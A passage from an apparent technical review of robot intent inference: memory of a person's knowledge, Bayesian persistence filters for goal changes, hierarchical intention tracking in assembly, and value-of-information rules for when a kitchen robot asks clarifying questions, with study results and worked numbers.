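RoboMME tests memory for objects and events, not for a partner's intent. The instruction states the goal, and the robot has no partner whose glances or changes of mind it could interpret. Yu and colleagues' real-robot tests come slightly closer. While the robot moved bottles from a basket to a bin, a person sometimes removed a bottle from the bin or added one, so the robot couldn't rely on what it currently saw. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with their selected patches, 4 with sampled frames, and none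 when the VLA had no memory. But it only had to keep its own count, not work out what the person wanted.

The distinction between single frames and ongoing processes probably applies to intent as well. One frame can show which muffin someone pointed at, and EDITH's keyframe is a simple way to store that information. How far someone has got with a chair is more like a count, and the evidence that a cook is making a parfait rather than oatmeal also builds up over time. A robot that helps with a long task seems to need both types of memory, although no published study appears to have compared them on inferring a person's intent.

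Scores for sampled frames may also be misleadingly high for this purpose, because RoboMME's episodes are short. At 16 tokens per frame, 512 tokens hold 32 frames, which are 0.75 seconds apart when spread over 24 seconds but 56 seconds apart when spread over half an hour. At the wider spacing, a 0.6-second glance has about a 1% chance of appearing in any of the frames. A retriever that scores every frame could still find the glance, but only if it scores the glance as relevant.

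A robot with a recurrent state can also miss a glance if it updates that state only once per action chunk. *μVLA* avoids this by running the network at every step and carrying out only the first movement of each chunk. The network therefore runs eight times as often as it would if the robot carried out full chunks.

### Keeping track of what the person knows

The robot also needs memory to infer what the person knows. In the earlier example, the robot moved the milk to the counter while the cook's back was turned. To understand why the cook then walks to the fridge, the robot has to remember that it moved the milk and that the cook didn't see it do so.

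It could keep this information in an explicit record, for example:

| Object | Where it is | Where the cook last saw it | Has anyone told the cook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | Counter | Fridge | No |
| Eggs | Fridge | Fridge | – |

Inverse planning software could use such a record directly as an estimate of the person's own beliefs. If the robot acts strangely, a developer can read the table and correct it. The glasses would supply much of the evidence, since they film roughly what the cook sees. HEIR's annotations already include whether each object is visible to the robot's cameras, and similar annotations could cover the person's view.

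But somebody has to decide which facts go into the table. If it lists only the positions of objects, it will omit the cook's mistaken belief that the oven is already hot. An object can also be in the picture without the cook noticing it. And a wrong entry can mislead the robot for a long time. Chen and colleagues point out the same risk for their progress record, where a subtask wrongly marked as finished misleads every later decision. They limit the damage by listing the subtasks the system has started separately from those the small VLM has confirmed. A record of awareness could similarly separate what was in the cook's view from what the cook looked at or mentioned.

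The alternative is to leave the information in a recurrent state or in the internal activity of a large model, so that nobody has to choose in advance which facts to store. Nayak and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models encode beliefs in this way. But the information is hard to extract. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to read the progress of a task from their recurrent state. Its typical error was about 19% of the length of the task, even though progress is a single number and their training explicitly encouraged the state to contain it.

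Training may also fail to teach the network to track the person's awareness at all. By Yu and colleagues' measure, the best memory keeps whatever helps predict the demonstrator's actions. If no demonstration includes a person who is wrong about where something is, what the person has seen never affects the right action, and an ideal memory would discard it. Solving this would take more than extra recordings of ordinary sessions, because some demonstrations would have to show someone moving the milk while the cook isn't looking and the robot responding.

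A written summary like MEM's might be a reasonable compromise, because people can read it and it doesn't need a fixed list of facts, but it currently describes only what the robot has done. For example, "I moved the milk to the counter" would explain why the cook walked to the fridge only if the summary added "while the cook was at the sink".

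## Robots that allow for a change of goal

Whatever kind of memory a robot has, its information about a person's intent can go out of date. A cook may finish one step and start the next, or give up on a smoothie and make a parfait. The *fixed-intent assumption* is that neither happens within the window over which the robot infers or acts. HEIR's live system relies on it for the length of a request, and EDITH for the length of a subtask. Nayak and colleagues write it as

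q(τ + 1) ≈ q(τ), for all t in [τ, τ + ΔT]

Here *q* is the person's intent, τ counts time on a slow clock, and *t* is the ordinary time at which new video arrives. The paper assumes that intent stays roughly the same while video comes in over a period ΔT. It gives no value for ΔT, and its multiple-choice questions about short clips don't test what happens when someone changes their mind. The assumption is less harmful here than in a Bayesian filter, because the system builds its belief afresh from retrieved memories instead of updating an old one.

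Benchmarks can also build in the assumption that a person's goal stays fixed. Pan and colleagues had annotators cut their videos so that each clip contained one immediate goal, which means the clips don't test whether a model can detect a change of goal. Auditors checked 756 of the clips and found that 724 met all the criteria.

### Why the assumption is often reasonable

The best argument for the assumption is that a goal usually lasts longer than a single movement. *Open-ended Hierarchical Streaming Video Understanding with Vision Language Models* (2025) gives the average durations of goals, steps and substeps in two collections of first-person video.

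| Collection | Goal | Step | Substep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens 100 | 500 s | 22.7 s | 3.0 s |
| Ego-Exo4D | 308 s | 32.7 s | 11.2 s |

If steps follow one another without gaps, a random two-second window in the kitchen videos has roughly a 9% chance of containing the end of a step. The chance is about two thirds for the end of a substep, but only about 0.4% for the end of a goal, so treating the goal as fixed for two seconds is nearly always right.

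A longer window also lets the robot pool evidence, which reduces noise. If each reading of the video points to the wrong goal 25% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five readings is wrong about 10% of the time, and a vote over nine about 5%. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (2026), a study of how VLMs predict an action from its first moments, warns that early evidence is often ambiguous and that a robot which commits too soon can be disruptive or unsafe.

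If the person changes goals after the fifth of nine readings, most of the votes still reflect the old goal. A short window makes the robot change its guess too readily, and a long one makes it slow to detect a change. No single window length suits both a three-second substep and an eight-minute goal.

### What it costs when the goal changes

A Bayesian filter that treats the goal as fixed keeps counting evidence from the start of the interaction, even after the person changes goal. If the robot starts with no preference between goals A and B, and ten observations each favour A by 3 to 1, the odds for A become 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. If the person then switches to B, and each new observation favours B by 3 to 1, each one divides those odds by three. The odds return to even after ten new observations, and B becomes more likely only after the eleventh.

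The remedy is to put back the sum that drops out of the update when the goal can't change. If the goal has a 0.95 chance of persisting at each step, the update for A is

b′(A) ∝ P(o | A) · [0.95 b(A) + 0.05 b(B)]

and the update for B is the same with the letters exchanged. After the first ten observations, this filter gives A a probability of 0.974. It never gets close to certainty, because it always allows that the person might have just switched.

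At the first observation for B, the filter lowers A's share to 0.95 × 0.974 + 0.05 × 0.026 = 0.927, which leaves 0.073 for B. It then multiplies B's share by three, giving 0.219, and rescales both shares to sum to one, so B's becomes 0.219 / (0.927 + 0.219) = 0.191. The table shows the remaining steps.

| New observations for B | Probability of B, fixed goal | Probability of B, 0.95 chance of persisting |
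|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.723 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.974 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.974 |

The second filter gives B the higher probability at the third new observation. At one observation per second, the robot stops fetching things for the old goal eight seconds sooner.

This filter also raises more false alarms than the fixed-goal filter when the goal has not changed. Three misleading observations in a row are enough to make it switch to B, while the fixed-goal filter would still give A odds of 2,187 to 1. The next table shows how the risk of a false switch grows as the filter assumes a lower chance that the goal persists, if the person still wants A and each observation mistakenly points to B a quarter of the time.

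| Chance of persisting | New observations before B leads | Chance that this many in a row are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed goal) | 11 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 in 16 |

The one-in-64 chance recurs as the robot keeps observing. Over 100 independent observations, the filter with the 0.95 setting has at least a 70% chance of switching to B at some point, even though the person wanted A throughout. A mistaken switch does little harm if the robot only looks towards the wrong shelf, but it does more if the robot takes away a bowl that the cook still needs.

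A persistence filter makes a robot steadier than it would be if it relied only on the newest reading. With two goals, a 0.5 chance of persisting would remove the influence of past readings, so the filter would follow each new one. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026) tried a persistence filter in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, using a VLM that estimates which of five instructions a person is carrying out while steering a robot arm. The VLM uses cameras above the table and on the robot's wrist. The filter gives the current instruction a 0.90 chance of persisting and each of the other four a 0.025 chance of replacing it.

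In one recording, the VLM's best guess changed 24 times without the filter and twice with it. Across the test recordings, the filter cut the rate of wrong switches from 3.84% to 1.05%, while accuracy stayed at about 79%. However, it also made the system overconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7.62% to 17.31%. One likely reason is that successive readings of almost the same scene, such as the ten frames of a single glance, aren't independent. Du and colleagues add that the filter can delay the response to a real change of goal. They don't report the length of the delay, and each of their demonstrations followed a single instruction, so none contained a real change.

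### Tracking intent at several levels

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2022) runs a separate filter at each level of a person's intent. A single filter with one persistence probability would treat a three-second substep and an eight-minute goal as equally likely to continue from one moment to the next. Huang, Mun and colleagues proposed the method because a tracker that assumes a fixed intent can settle on an answer before the person moves to the next step. They expected higher levels to need a larger probability of persisting, since people change them less often. They also kept some probability on finished steps, because the person may return to one after a failed attempt.

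In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) developed the method further and tested it on a small assembly task. A person lines up four pairs of electrical connectors in any order, and a robot arm pushes each pair together. The robot can't detect a failed push, so the person has to notice it, take hold of the arm and guide it back to the part.

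The lower level of the tree contains the places the person's hand may be heading for: the four parts, the area with the spare pieces, and the robot's gripper. The upper level contains two ways of working. In *coexistence*, the person and the robot work side by side, and the robot avoids the person's hand. In *cooperation*, the person wants to guide the robot's arm, so the robot moves towards the hand. Reaching for the gripper belongs under cooperation, and everything else belongs under coexistence.

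Evidence passes up the tree. The software first calculates how well the newest wrist position fits each place, assuming that a hand moves roughly straight towards its target. It then averages these values within each branch:

P(x | parent) = Σ P(x | child) P(child | parent)

where *x* is the new wrist position, the sum runs over the children of that parent, and P(child | parent) is what the filter predicted before seeing *x*. After updating the upper level, the software passes the conclusion back down by multiplying each child's probability within its branch by the new probability of the parent.

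Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two parts are left. Under coexistence, the filter predicts that the hand is heading for part 1 with a probability of 0.6 and part 2 with 0.4. The new wrist position has a probability of 0.1 if the hand is heading for part 1, 0.2 for part 2 and 0.6 for the gripper. Its probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 under coexistence and 0.6 under cooperation. If the filter had predicted coexistence with a probability of 0.8, the probability of cooperation rises from 0.2 to 0.52. The filter then divides the remaining 0.48 between part 1 (0.21) and part 2 (0.28), with a difference of 0.01 due to rounding. This keeps the robot's estimate of where the hand is going consistent with its estimate of how the person wants to work.

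The system updates 30 times a second and allows the intent to change at each update. At both levels, the probability that the intent stays the same from one update to the next is 0.99. At this rate, an intent lasts only 3.3 seconds on average, so the system allows for much more frequent changes than 0.99 seems to suggest. Using the same value at both levels also departs from the earlier idea that higher levels should change less often. In practice, delays keep the robot steady. It counts a part as being worked on only after the part's probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds, and it switches to cooperation after the probability of cooperation has exceeded 0.9 for half a second.

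When the robot starts moving towards the person's hand, a second tree takes over to check that the robot has interpreted the person's intent correctly. It has the same lower level, but its upper level classifies the hand as still approaching the gripper ("normal") or heading for one of the other places ("abnormal"). If one of those places has a probability above 0.8 for more than a second, the robot goes back to its own work. Physical contact confirms the robot's interpretation, and the person can then guide the arm.

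The second tree uses the same wrist measurements as the first, so it would share any error in them. Its advantage is that its input includes what the person does next. In one trial, a participant reached for the robot because they thought a push had failed, realised that it hadn't, and pulled back. The first reading of their intent was correct at the time, but the intent then changed.

### What the user study measured

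Ten participants used each of four versions of the robot six times, which gave 57 to 60 valid trials per version. One version only worked alongside the person and couldn't go back to a failed part. Another moved only when the person guided it. The other two tracked both levels of intent, one with the verification tree and one without it.

| Version | Time | Person's average force | Person's energy | Failed parts per trial |
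|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence only | 103 s | – | – | 1.84 |
| Cooperation only | 64 s | 9.42 N | 31.8 J | 0 |
| Both levels | 171 s | 1.33 N | 13.4 J | 0 |
| Both levels, with verification | 167 s | 1.03 N | 8.9 J | 0 |

The tracking versions fixed every failure and required much less effort than guiding the arm by hand, but took more than twice as long. The robot ran at 30% of its maximum speed for safety.

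The benefit of verification is clearest in trials where the robot wrongly inferred at least once that the person wanted to cooperate. In those trials, participants used 9.3 joules with verification and 20.5 without it. They also rated the robot's understanding of how they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with verification and 3.7 without it. However, the two tracking versions scored lower on perceived safety, at 3.7 and 3.4, than the simpler robots, at 4.1 and 4.3. One participant felt unsafe because the robot was trying to avoid them and cooperate with them at the same time.

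With verification, about a third of the robot's approaches were such false starts. Each trial had an average of 1.74 real recoveries and 0.86 approaches that the person didn't want or no longer wanted. The verification tree shortened these unwanted approaches, but the robot still had to start moving towards the person before it could find out whether they wanted it to.

The study is weaker evidence for letting the intent change. Huang and colleagues didn't test a version with the same two levels and a fixed intent, so the results can't show how much the 0.99 setting helped. Most of the changes were also of an expected kind. Participants moved from part to part in whatever order they chose, but all wanted four finished connectors throughout.

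### When the person changes their mind

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) deals with a change in the overall goal. A person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and the person may switch to another recipe partway through. The robot has a list of the recipes and a bank of action sequences for completing them.

The robot checks whether the person's actions still make sense together, rather than adjusting a probability a little at each step. It keeps up to three candidate sequences, each made of past actions that could all serve one recipe. When the person does something new, the robot adds that action to every candidate. If at least one result fits a sequence in the bank, the robot assumes that the goal is the same. If none fits, as when someone making a salad reaches for the chocolate, it concludes that the person has switched goals.

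The robot then decides which earlier actions still matter. Chopping fruit is useful for both a smoothie and a parfait, while switching on the blender is useful only for the smoothie. The robot ranks the person's past actions by how many recipes include them and drops the least common ones until the rest, along with the newest action, fit a single recipe. It repeats this to get up to three possible histories.

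For each history, the robot builds a tree of possible moves, alternating between its own turns and the person's. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only the five most likely actions at each point and looks three moves ahead. It scores actions higher if they would help with many of the recipes still possible, then adds up the scores across the trees. It carries out the best first move and plans again after the person responds. Since nobody can repeat an action, taking the widely useful ones leaves the person with actions that reveal more about the goal. Even with these limits, choosing a move takes two to five seconds.

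The researchers mainly compared the persistence filter with a recursive Bayesian method, which also lets the goal change between steps but uses only a short history of actions. They also compared it with two methods that assume a fixed goal. They simulated all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, which averaged 28.7 steps when the cook made no mistakes. One simulated cook never switched recipes, another switched once at random, and a third also made mistakes with probability 0.1 at each step.

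When the cook switched goals, the new method found the new goal sooner, guessed correctly more often and wasted fewer steps than the other methods. This was also true for the cook who made mistakes. When the cook never switched, the new method made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task, at about the same point as the Bayesian method. So in this test, allowing for a change didn't make the robot much slower to recognise a constant goal.

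The comparison doesn't show how much detecting the switch helped on its own, because the new method also chose actions that made the person's goal easier to infer, while the Bayesian method only observed. The real-world evidence is a single demonstration in which one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt into the glass instead of the blender, while the Bayesian method didn't detect it until the last step. In both cases, a guess counted as correct if the right recipe was among the top three.

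The consistency check can miss a change of goal. If someone switches from making a smoothie to making a parfait, but their next few actions would suit either, the old explanation still fits and the robot detects nothing. A persistence filter could still shift its belief toward the parfait if those actions were more common when making one. The check is also better suited to evidence that can rule out a recipe, such as yogurt in the wrong container, than to glances, since people making a salad may well look at the chocolate.

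### From wrists and recipes to first-person video

Neither system infers intent from first-person video. Huang and colleagues track the position of the right wrist with two depth cameras, one above the table and one to the side, and detect contact with a force sensor on the arm. In the cooking demonstration, the person said each action aloud, and software matched the words to a list of known actions.

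The wrist tracker would be hard to adapt to smart glasses, because the picture shifts whenever the wearer's head moves. The software would need to locate the glasses in the room before it could tell which part the hand is approaching. The recipe method would need a VLM to name each action correctly. The person takes about 14 of the 28.7 steps, so even a VLM that was right 90% of the time would make at least one error in 77% of sessions. The simulated cook's mistakes suggest that the method can tolerate some wrong actions, but a recognition error would also leave the robot with a false record of what is in the bowl.

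The filter itself carries over more easily. Du and colleagues score each instruction by how likely the VLM is to produce it after seeing the images, and the same calculation would work with images from glasses. However, the filter needs the probability of the images given the goal, and the VLM's score is closer to the probability of the goal given the images. The score therefore includes the VLM's prior expectations about the goal. If a VLM gives tea a 60% probability and coffee 40% whatever the video shows, a fixed-goal filter that counts this as new evidence ten times ends up with odds of 58 to 1 for tea. A persistence filter limits how far this bias accumulates but doesn't remove it.

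Open-ended language is a further problem, since all three systems choose from a fixed list of goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the list as the interaction goes on. For example, if the person has just opened the oven, the model may add putting food in it. The system generates many proposals in parallel, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops once it estimates a 0.95 chance that another proposal would repeat an earlier goal. This estimate is 1 − f/n, where *n* is the number of proposals so far and *f* is the number of goals proposed only once. With 20 proposals and one such goal, the estimate is 0.95.

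A filter then compares the person's joystick movements with the movement each goal would require. It caps the probability of any goal at 0.95, which has much the same effect as a persistence probability. In the earlier example, the cap would hold the odds for A at 19 to 1, and B would again become more probable than A at the third new observation. If the person's movements fit none of the goals, the robot stops helping and the language model uses this mismatch to propose new goals. This partly solves the cocoa problem, in which the true goal is missing from the list.

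In a study with 12 participants, Fu and colleagues found that people spent less time steering with this system than without assistance and succeeded about as often. Eleven of them preferred it to the alternatives. But a joystick gives the robot a continuous signal of where the person wants it to go, which it wouldn't get from someone chopping vegetables next to it. The study also didn't measure how quickly the system detected that a person had abandoned a goal.

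Newer VLMs can describe intent at two levels in free-form text. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained one to watch a robot that a person is steering and name both the current action, such as picking up an apple, and the "mission" it serves, such as putting the apple on a plate. On a scale where 1 means the description has the same meaning as the correct one, it scored 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions, while the other models tested scored at most 0.581 and 0.564. Each prediction takes about 0.7 seconds, which is fast enough to follow most steps in a kitchen.

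However, each test clip starts where an action starts, so the model never has to detect that one action has ended and another begun. In the live trials, the history began when the person last took control, and the person had to approve the predicted mission before the robot continued. Jia and colleagues also note that the model does not provide calibrated confidence, which a filter would need to weigh a new description against the old belief. The model also uses the robot's cameras rather than glasses.

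*COOPERA* (2025) comes closer in its inputs, giving a model images from both the robot's and the person's viewpoint. It asks the model for five possible intentions in plain language, but requires that the new intention not repeat earlier ones. This encourages the model to expect change, perhaps too strongly, since a cook who stops to answer the door usually goes back to making the same soup.

First-person recordings could provide better estimates of how long intents last. *Ego4D Goal-Step* labels everyday video with goals, steps and substeps, the levels that a hierarchical tracker needs. A developer could use such labels to set the probability that an intent continues from one update to the next. For example, with the durations from EPIC-Kitchens, one update per second and a constant risk of change, this probability is about 0.67 for substeps, 0.96 for steps and 0.998 for goals. A filter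 using these values could switch quickly to a new substep but require more evidence before switching to a new goal.

These averages mostly describe people moving on to the next thing rather than giving up on a plan. Researchers still seem to lack first-person video in which people abandon a goal at a known moment and, at other times, merely hesitate or look around. With such video, they could measure how many seconds a system takes to detect a change and how often it reports one that didn't happen. One way to record it would be to have people act out scripts, as WAGIBench does, and write a change of mind into some of them.

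## Asking or probing when the goal is unclear

Watching for longer sometimes gives the filter no new evidence about the goal. Suppose someone asks for "something healthy" and starts fetching tomatoes, cucumber and lettuce, which could go into a salad or a stew. Each trip to the shelf is about equally likely under both goals, so the robot's belief stays about the same, as it did when the tea or coffee drinker took a mug. The goal becomes clear when the first ingredient goes into a bowl or a pan, but by then the robot has missed many of its chances to help.

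People also don't make an extra effort to show their goals. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) describes a physician walking down a hospital corridor towards two patients' rooms. A service robot may reach the medicine cabinet before it can tell which patient the physician is visiting. The physician could choose a route that reveals the destination, but earlier research suggests that people working in a team don't think about this.

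The robot can get the missing evidence by asking, or by acting in a way that makes the person's next move more informative. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a self-driving car makes a small probing move before it merges into a lane, and the other driver's change of speed helps show whether they are aggressive, neutral or cooperative. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' assembly robot moved towards a person's hand and checked whether they still wanted to take hold of it.

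### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from having the information before making it. In terms of costs, this is

value = (average cost of the best action now) − (average cost of the best action after the answer)

Suppose a robot is 70% confident that a person wants a particular screwdriver. Fetching the wrong one adds 20 seconds to the task, and asking adds 4. If the robot acts immediately, it will be wrong 30% of the time, for an average delay of 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds. Asking adds less time than that, so the robot should ask, provided the answer will be clear and correct. At 85% confidence, the average delay from acting immediately is only 0.15 × 20 = 3 seconds, so the robot should fetch the screwdriver without asking. At 80%, both options add an average of 4 seconds.

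This example leaves out the annoyance of being asked, which may grow with each question, and the harm a mistake could cause. If a mistake were as bad as losing 200 seconds, the robot should ask unless it was at least 98% confident, and some injuries can't sensibly be measured in lost seconds.

The robot's confidence can also be too high, as it was with Du and colleagues' persistence filter, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 17 points. A robot that was overconfident by that much and reported 85% confidence would be right only 68% of the time. Acting would then lose 6.4 seconds on average, so the robot should ask, but its inflated confidence would lead it to act instead.

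### Goals without a fixed list

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language* (December 2025) includes a rule for when to ask. Ghose and colleagues designed their method, BALI, for a robot that takes turns with a person to prepare a meal. A language model proposes possible dishes, scores them, and revises the list as the person acts and speaks. The model works from a one-sentence summary of the interaction, which gives the likely dish, the current phase, the items in use and sensible next steps. The summary keeps the robot from overreacting to a single ambiguous action.

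BALI combines speech and actions by scoring what the robot could do next. For each possible dish *g*, a language model judges how relevant each action *a* is, which gives a score F_g(a). It does the same for each preference *l* that the person has expressed, such as "sweet" or "healthy". The total score is

S(a) = Σ_g w_g F_g(a) + Σ_l w_l F_l(a)

where the weights *w* set the importance of each dish and preference. Fetching fruit scores well if the candidates are fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait and the person has asked for something healthy. The robot then plans a few turns ahead, much like the one that followed changes of recipe, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

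Before planning, the robot decides whether to ask a question. It measures its uncertainty by the *entropy* of its belief, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is zero when it is certain and log *n* when *n* goals are equally likely. It asks if

H > C(t) · log n

Here C(t) is the cost of interrupting. It is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row.

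Dividing both sides by log *n* puts the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. With two possible goals, 70% confidence gives an uncertainty of 0.88 and 85% gives 0.61. Setting the interruption penalty to 0.72 would put the threshold at 80%, as in the screwdriver example. But the rule has no term for how serious a mistake would be, so with the same setting the robot would ask just as readily about a spoon as about a hot pan. The rule also compares the interruption penalty with the robot's total uncertainty, without checking how much any question would reduce it.

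The robot uses that reduction to choose what to ask. For each candidate question, it calculates how each possible answer would change its belief and how much entropy would remain on average. Suppose oatmeal and a parfait are equally likely, and the person would answer "warm" 90% of the time if they wanted oatmeal and 10% of the time if they wanted a parfait. Asking "warm or chilled?" would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47. Asking whether they want fruit would leave it at 1 bit if both dishes contain fruit.

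For simplicity, BALI treats all answers to a question as equally likely. This is reasonable when the robot considers the dishes about equally likely, but when it is already fairly sure the goal is oatmeal, the assumption gives too much weight to the answer "chilled".

### What the questions achieved

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated sessions. Each had a different pair of preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and one of 30 recipes that fitted both. The recipes averaged 22.7 steps. The robot didn't have the list of recipes in the main test, and the simulated person never made a mistake.

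One baseline had a language model choose each action from the stated preferences, without planning ahead. Another used only the person's actions, not the preferences. A third, called GOOD, estimated the probabilities of open-ended goals but updated them from dialogue alone. Accuracy is the share of time steps when the robot's best guess was right, and mistakes are unnecessary steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Right dish in top three | Mistakes per session |
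|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model only | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Large language model only | 45.4% | 74.9% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI was barely better than GOOD at naming the dish but made just over a third as many mistakes. It probably made fewer mistakes because its scoring favours actions that suit several of the likely dishes, so the robot can help before it knows which one is right.

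Asking questions mainly improved the robot's guesses. The robot asked roughly two questions per session, which raised accuracy by 17.7 points with the small model and prevented about 0.8 mistakes per session, assuming the version without questions also used the small model. If questions and mistakes took as long as in the screwdriver example, the robot would spend about 8 seconds asking to save 16.

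The benefit of asking depended on what the robot knew about the recipes. When it had the list of 30 dishes, asking questions raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 64.0% and cut mistakes from 1.9 to 1.6. When it also had many examples of how people could prepare each dish, asking questions raised accuracy from 68.4% to 95.0% and cut mistakes from 0.12 to zero. These examples linked dishes to ingredients and containers, so they may have helped the robot work out what an answer implied.

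The evidence from real people is much more limited. Ghose and colleagues ran three trials with members of their research group who hadn't worked on the project. In one, the participant asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables, and the robot asked whether they would assemble the dish in the pan or the bowl. The participant answered "the bowl", which pointed to a salad. The robot's planning took 12 to 14 seconds per turn, about three times as long as the question took in the screwdriver example. Participants said each action aloud, as in the demonstration where the cook switched recipes.

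### Asking only when the answer would change something

An answer can reduce a robot's uncertainty without being useful. If the robot doesn't know whether someone wants red or white sauce but has to boil the pasta first either way, asking won't change its next action. The information gain from the answer is positive, but the value of information for that action is zero.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares asking because the answer would be useful with asking because the system is uncertain. Its system, REVOIR, generates several possible intents, simulates the person's answer under each, and estimates how well it could then act. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the exchange, is better than that of acting immediately. On a set of ambiguous written questions, two versions that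 relied on uncertainty instead gave answers of similar quality with one of the language models, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

The researchers also tested REVOIR in a text simulation of household cooking in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than a system that always asked, so asking more doesn't guarantee a better result. Both tests used simulated users.

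Sometimes the best way to get information is to act and let the person object. When REVOIR's users could correct an answer easily, the system asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. If saying "no, the other one" took only 3 seconds in total, a robot acting at 70% confidence would lose an average of 0.9 seconds, much less than asking a question would take. But putting a screwdriver back takes longer than rewriting a sentence, and the robot has to be able to accept corrections. EDITH has no step for asking or for cancelling a request.

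### Interruptions and unclear answers

To measure how much a robot's question burdens a person, Mannem and colleagues had 30 participants complete 15 trials each. In each trial, the participant walked to one of four stations while remembering ten words, and a robot had to bring the right coloured pen for writing them down. The robot asked where the participant was going. An operator secretly controlled the robot, and it brought the right pen whatever the participant answered.

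The robot's questions did little harm to participants' memory. Participants remembered about 7.5 words with or without the questions, and only one of 27 comparisons with the question-free trial showed a significant difference. But they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked questions, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. This may be partly because the trial without questions always came first, or because the robot never seemed to need the answer. A metronome set the participants' walking pace, so the study couldn't measure whether the questions slowed them down.

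Participants found "What station are you going to?" significantly more distracting than no question, but yes-or-no questions about a station or one of its symbols were not. Questions from five metres away were also more distracting. Mannem and colleagues suggest that the robot ask while it is close, even if it may not need the answer, rather than risk having to ask from further away later.

A robot can also ask while it has other work to do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a mathematical study of software agents, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) separately model the drawbacks of notifying a person, getting an answer and waiting. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while the agent continues. A kitchen robot could similarly ask which sauce to make while fetching a pot it needs for either one.

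The screwdriver example also assumes that the answer is clear and correct. If the answer led the robot to the wrong tool 10% of the time, asking would take 4 seconds plus an average of 2 seconds for wrong fetches. That is the same 6-second average delay as acting immediately at 70% confidence, so asking would no longer save time.

In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) tried to get better answers by asking about a single visible feature. Their software chooses the feature that best separates the possible objects. If several features separate them equally well, it picks the one people find easiest to remember, based on rankings from 1,200 people. Writing and colour usually ranked highly, while size and material ranked low. A typical question is "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

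In an online test with photographs, answers to these questions identified the right object 88.5% of the time. The success rate was 79.4% when a VLM could ask anything and 73.7% when it had to choose one feature itself. With two equally likely objects and the same delays as before, guessing would add 10 seconds on average. Asking would add 6.3 seconds at the highest success rate and 9.3 at the lowest, so a badly chosen question would save less than a second. The test covered only a first question about objects the software had already detected, with no robot and no chance to recover from a wrong answer.

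### Making the next move more revealing

People can't always talk to a robot, for instance because they are in another conversation or have a disability that makes speech difficult. Even when they can, describing every step is a burden. Mainly for these reasons, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, tried to use the robot's actions to get people to reveal their goals.

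They call a situation a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would do different things next. For each goal, the robot has a bank of plausible ways to reach it, from which it estimates the probability of each next action. It then adds up the differences between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here *s* is the situation, πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions under goal *i*, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

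Suppose a person making a salad puts the kale in the bowl 90% of the time and in the pan 10% of the time, and a person making a stew does the reverse. If the two dishes start out equally likely, seeing the kale go into the bowl makes the odds nine to one for salad. While the person is still gathering ingredients that both dishes need, each action is equally likely under either goal, so seeing it doesn't change the odds.

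To create the informative situation, the robot gathers the remaining shared ingredients itself. As in the recipe-switching study, this leaves the person with more specific actions, such as adding the kale to a container. The robot looks up to four moves ahead and scores each sequence on its usefulness across many dishes and how much it would reveal about the person's goal. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone.

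In simulations with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this robot caused 0.7 extra steps per session. A robot that chose whichever action was expected to change its belief most caused 7.0 extra steps, because it often took informative but unhelpful actions. Another robot, which updated its belief from the person's actions without trying to make those actions more revealing, caused 11.0. A version of the new method that ignored earlier actions caused 9.5, and would fetch items that no recipe used together, such as a glass and a mixing spoon.

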